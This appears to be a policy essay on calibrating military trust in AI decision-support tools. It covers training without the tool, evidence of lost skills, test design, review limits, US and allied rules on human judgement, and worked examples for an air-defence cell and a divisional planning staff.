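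The armed forces have announced a good deal of AI training in 2026, mostly for purposes other than calibrating trust. *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) reports that Frank Kendall, a former secretary of the Air Force, called simulations and exercises key to boosting trust between operators and uncrewed combat aircraft. Simulations are a good idea, but they must also be able to lower trust when the aircraft perform poorly. *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields* (Stassis, 2026) describes a RAND report that recommends airmen build AI skills through a series of short certificates. This would suit tools that keep changing better than a single course would.

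The main obstacle to giving everyone practice with a failing tool is the number of users. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI service, has reached 1.5 million users, according to *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026). One hour of practice for each of them would take 1.5 million hours, or about a year's work for 800 people. It makes more sense to start with the officers who approve targets and plans.

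### Working without the tool

Officers can catch a tool's errors only if they still know how to do the job themselves. In 2014, Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and took away the automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and noticing that an instrument had failed. Staff work is nearly all mental, which suggests that headquarters staff who rely on AI tools could lose the skills they need to check them.

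In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported on experienced Polish endoscopists who had begun using AI to find growths in the bowel. They found at least one such growth in 28.4 per cent of examinations before the AI was introduced, but in only 22.4 per cent of those they did without it afterwards. This was not a randomised experiment, and other things may have changed at the clinics, but a fall of about a fifth within months is large enough to be a warning.

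Regular exercises without the tool should limit the loss of skill, and they also prepare a staff for jamming. They take more hours than any other kind of training because the staff works more slowly without the tool. Nobody has established how often they are needed. A provision in the Senate's draft defence bill for 2027 would require the Pentagon to assess how AI affects "essential warfighter skills" (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

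### Test results that fit the mission

This training depends on someone knowing how well the tool performs. A single accuracy figure does little to help an officer who wants to know how well the tool identifies trucks at night, in rain, from a particular drone. The officer needs a breakdown of results by task and condition, which can be consulted in seconds and can correct both too much trust and too little.

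Producing them takes far more work. If a tool makes no mistakes in n tests, the statisticians' "rule of three" says that its true error rate is probably below 3/n, with 95 per cent confidence. Showing an error rate below 1 per cent therefore takes 300 tests without a single mistake. Five types of target, four kinds of weather and two sensors make 40 combinations, and

40 × 300 = 12,000 tests

Testing each new commercial model within Hegseth's 30-day target would mean running 400 tests a day. Software can run most of these overnight if the Army keeps a stock of pictures with known answers. The Army must also keep those pictures secret from the suppliers. Planning tools are slower to test because people have to judge the plans.

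Retesting an updated tool matters most when the old version did well. War on the Rocks cites the Boeing 737 Max. Boeing trusted the aircraft's new flight-control software partly because earlier systems had been reliable, and two airliners crashed. The software was not AI, but users of AI tools can make the same mistake of assuming that a good record carries over to a changed product.

Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has run the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) since 2023, with backing from the Pentagon's research office. CaTE develops ways to measure both how trustworthy a system is and how far its operators trust it. In 2025 it published a guidebook on developing and testing lethal autonomous weapons. Measuring the two together is the right approach, but commanders now use other AI systems besides weapons.

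Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request would cut the office of its director of operational testing by two-thirds. The Senate bill, however, would give that office more AI systems to check.

### Deciding who may accept what

Limits on what a tool may do and who may accept its output have an advantage over training and better screens because they still work when an officer's trust in the tool is wrong.

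*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending mission command to machines, so that a commander would monitor their results instead of controlling each step. The Australian doctrine it draws on ties trust to competence at an assigned task. An AI agent that schedules tanker aircraft well would therefore earn more freedom to schedule tankers, but not to choose targets.

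The US Air Force is working out its own approach to trust in AI agents. Leaders and operators will need new doctrine, training and permissions to become comfortable with them, according to *Will airmen trust AI?* (Tucker, 2026). The examples so far are cautious. AI may prepare promotion and award packages but will not select anyone, according to *US Air Force Launches AI Training Program for All Airmen* (Aviation A2Z, 2026). In the Air & Space Forces Association panel *AI Autonomy in the Fight*, Colonel Timothy Helfrich suggested using agents to fetch data that acquisition officers need. Mistakes in this work are seldom fatal, so it is a good place to learn how agents fail, although a board that sees only a summary can't tell whether the software left out an achievement.

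Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, wants to restrict AI to narrow uses at first. Operators would then have a "fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like, he says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. In effect, he is choosing tasks whose results people can check quickly. This will reduce over-reliance, but operators will lose the tool's help with the problems that people find hardest.

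For grave decisions, a headquarters can add a second reviewer. If each reviewer catches 60 per cent of errors independently, together they catch

1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 84 per cent

Suppose the first reviewer catches 60 per cent of the errors. If the second reviewer sees that approval, relaxes and catches only 20 per cent of the rest, the two together catch 68 per cent. The second reviewer should therefore see the evidence without the tool's ranking or the colleague's verdict. The two can work at the same time, so the second review takes more staff hours but adds little delay.

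Minimum review times are simpler to impose. The software could, for example, refuse any approval made in under two minutes. By itself this guarantees only that the officer waits, so it works better with a limit on the number of targets reviewed. Five reviewers who spend ten minutes on each target can handle 240 in an eight-hour shift, so if the tool proposes 1,000, the other 760 have to wait. The commander, rather than a tired lieutenant, must then openly choose between finding more reviewers, dropping some targets and accepting less care.

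A log that compares advice with outcomes can reveal both over-reliance and under-reliance, but only if it includes the advice that officers rejected. Units usually look again at what they have hit. But if the tool labels a vehicle a rocket launcher and an analyst dismisses it as civilian, nobody goes back to check whether the tool was right. Sending a drone to re-examine one in 20 rejected labels would take a few flights a week and give a rough rate of under-reliance.

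Balis and O'Neill consider trust at the organisational level the hardest kind to get right and probably the most important. They doubt that more human oversight of the technology will prevent misuse. Requiring a second signature does little if both signatories know that a general wants a quick approval.

### What the rules require

American policy on human judgement rests on Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites an official explanation that "appropriate" is flexible because no single level suits every case. This flexibility is reasonable, but an officer cannot learn from the term whether 20 seconds is enough time to exercise that judgement.

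The directive's less famous requirements are more useful for calibrating trust. The operator's screen must clearly show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform. Such a display might have saved the American pilot killed when a Patriot battery shot down his F/A-18 after the battery's director ordered the launchers to ready. The services must certify that operators have trained on a weapon's capabilities, and must periodically review whether that training covers the weapon's limitations. They must also test later software changes to confirm that safety features still work.

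The directive excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so its requirements probably don't cover software that drafts plans or suggests targets to a staff. Tan (2026) writes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what an autonomous weapon is. The directive defines semi-autonomous weapons partly by how their makers intend them to work, and exempts them from the senior review that most autonomous weapons need. It also exempts operator-supervised defences against mass attacks on ships or bases.

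Allied rules use similar language. Britain asks for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons, and JSP 936, its 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers AI throughout defence. NATO's principles call for appropriate judgement and care and for clear human responsibility. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, compares the American, British and NATO wording and offers five draft procedures for units, because formal doctrine does not yet provide them.

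The 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, which the United States launched and more than 50 countries have endorsed, is more specific about training. It says that people who use or approve such systems should understand their limits well enough to make sound judgements in context and to reduce the risk of automation bias. It is not binding, and it does not address the opposite error of ignoring good advice.

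On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and required an annual review. It also set a 120-day deadline, 3 October, for standard testing methods and an AI curriculum that covers the technology's limitations. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive, so the 2023 text is still the version to use.

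Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator and former Marine, objected to any revision of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons directive that would shorten testing or limit human judgement. He also asked how the new version would guard against harm from AI targeting recommendations, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Extending the directive to cover such recommendations would close its largest gap.

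The Senate's draft bill would partly help bring trust into line with performance by requiring records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a repository of failures and near misses. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* adds that the bill would forbid planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not say what that judgement would involve. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate's language would become law.

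Lawmakers could define human control in measurable terms. For instance, a rule might require reviewers of AI-proposed targets to catch a stated share of planted errors under normal working conditions. A headquarters that gave its reviewers 20 seconds per target would probably fail, even if a reviewer signed off on every target. Witnesses told Congress in September that approval alone may not keep people in control, and this test would be one way to check whether it does.

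### An air-defence cell and a planning staff

An air-defence cell with 30 seconds to deal with each unidentified track needs almost entirely different methods for calibrating its trust in AI tools than a divisional staff with six hours to plan a river crossing.

The cell has no time to write down a judgement first, read an explanation or ask a second officer. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone company Epirus, stressed that trust in a system is crucial when threats leave only seconds to respond. His company sells such systems, but he is right that the crew must settle most questions of trust before the track appears.

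It can do so with a short table. Take again the tool that detects 95 per cent of hostile aircraft and wrongly flags 5 per cent of others, and the commander who needs odds of at least 9 to 1 before firing. Each "hostile" label multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19. One label is therefore enough, as before, if at least about 32 per cent of tracks are hostile. Two labels from independent sensors multiply the odds by 361, so they are enough if the starting odds are at least 9 to 361, which means about 2.4 per cent of tracks are hostile.

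| Share of tracks that are hostile | Evidence needed before firing |
|---|---|
| Under 2.4% | Two independent "hostile" labels and something more, such as an attack run |
| 2.4% to 32% | Two independent "hostile" labels |
| Over 32% | One "hostile" label |

The battalion sees more of the sky, so it estimates the share of tracks that are hostile and tells the cell which row applies. If it wrongly announces a mass raid when only 10 per cent of tracks are hostile, about one in three shots will be at an aircraft that isn't hostile. The rules of engagement and the law of war apply whichever row is in force.

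The tool labels the track within five seconds. The operator spends the next 15 seconds checking the second sensor and the list of friendly flights, which leaves ten seconds to decide and launch. The screen shows the row in force, the seconds remaining and what the system will do if nobody acts. In training, the cell deals with false labels and broken transponders at realistic rates, and with an occasional raid. After each shift, someone compares the labels with what the aircraft turned out to be, including the aircraft the crew let pass.

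The planning staff can afford slower remedies. One way to spend its 360 minutes is this:

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Staff outlines the problem and lists what would rule a plan out | 30 |
| Tool produces ten plans | 5 |
| Officers check each plan against the list, 5 minutes apiece | 50 |
| Officers who have not seen the tool's ranking examine the best three | 90 |
| A separate team attacks the leading plan | 45 |
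| Staff and tool each record forecasts, such as when the fuel will arrive | 20 |
| Commander decides | 20 |
| Staff writes the order | 60 |
| Subordinates explain the plan back to the commander | 40 |

The checks and forecasts take 235 minutes, nearly two-thirds of the total. The staff have time for them because the tool drafts ten plans in five minutes, and it would be a mistake to give up that time by ordering the crossing four hours early. If the bridge might collapse or the enemy might move sooner, the commander can cut the separate team's attack before cutting the first check, since a plan that ignores the division's fuel supply will fail even if the enemy does nothing.
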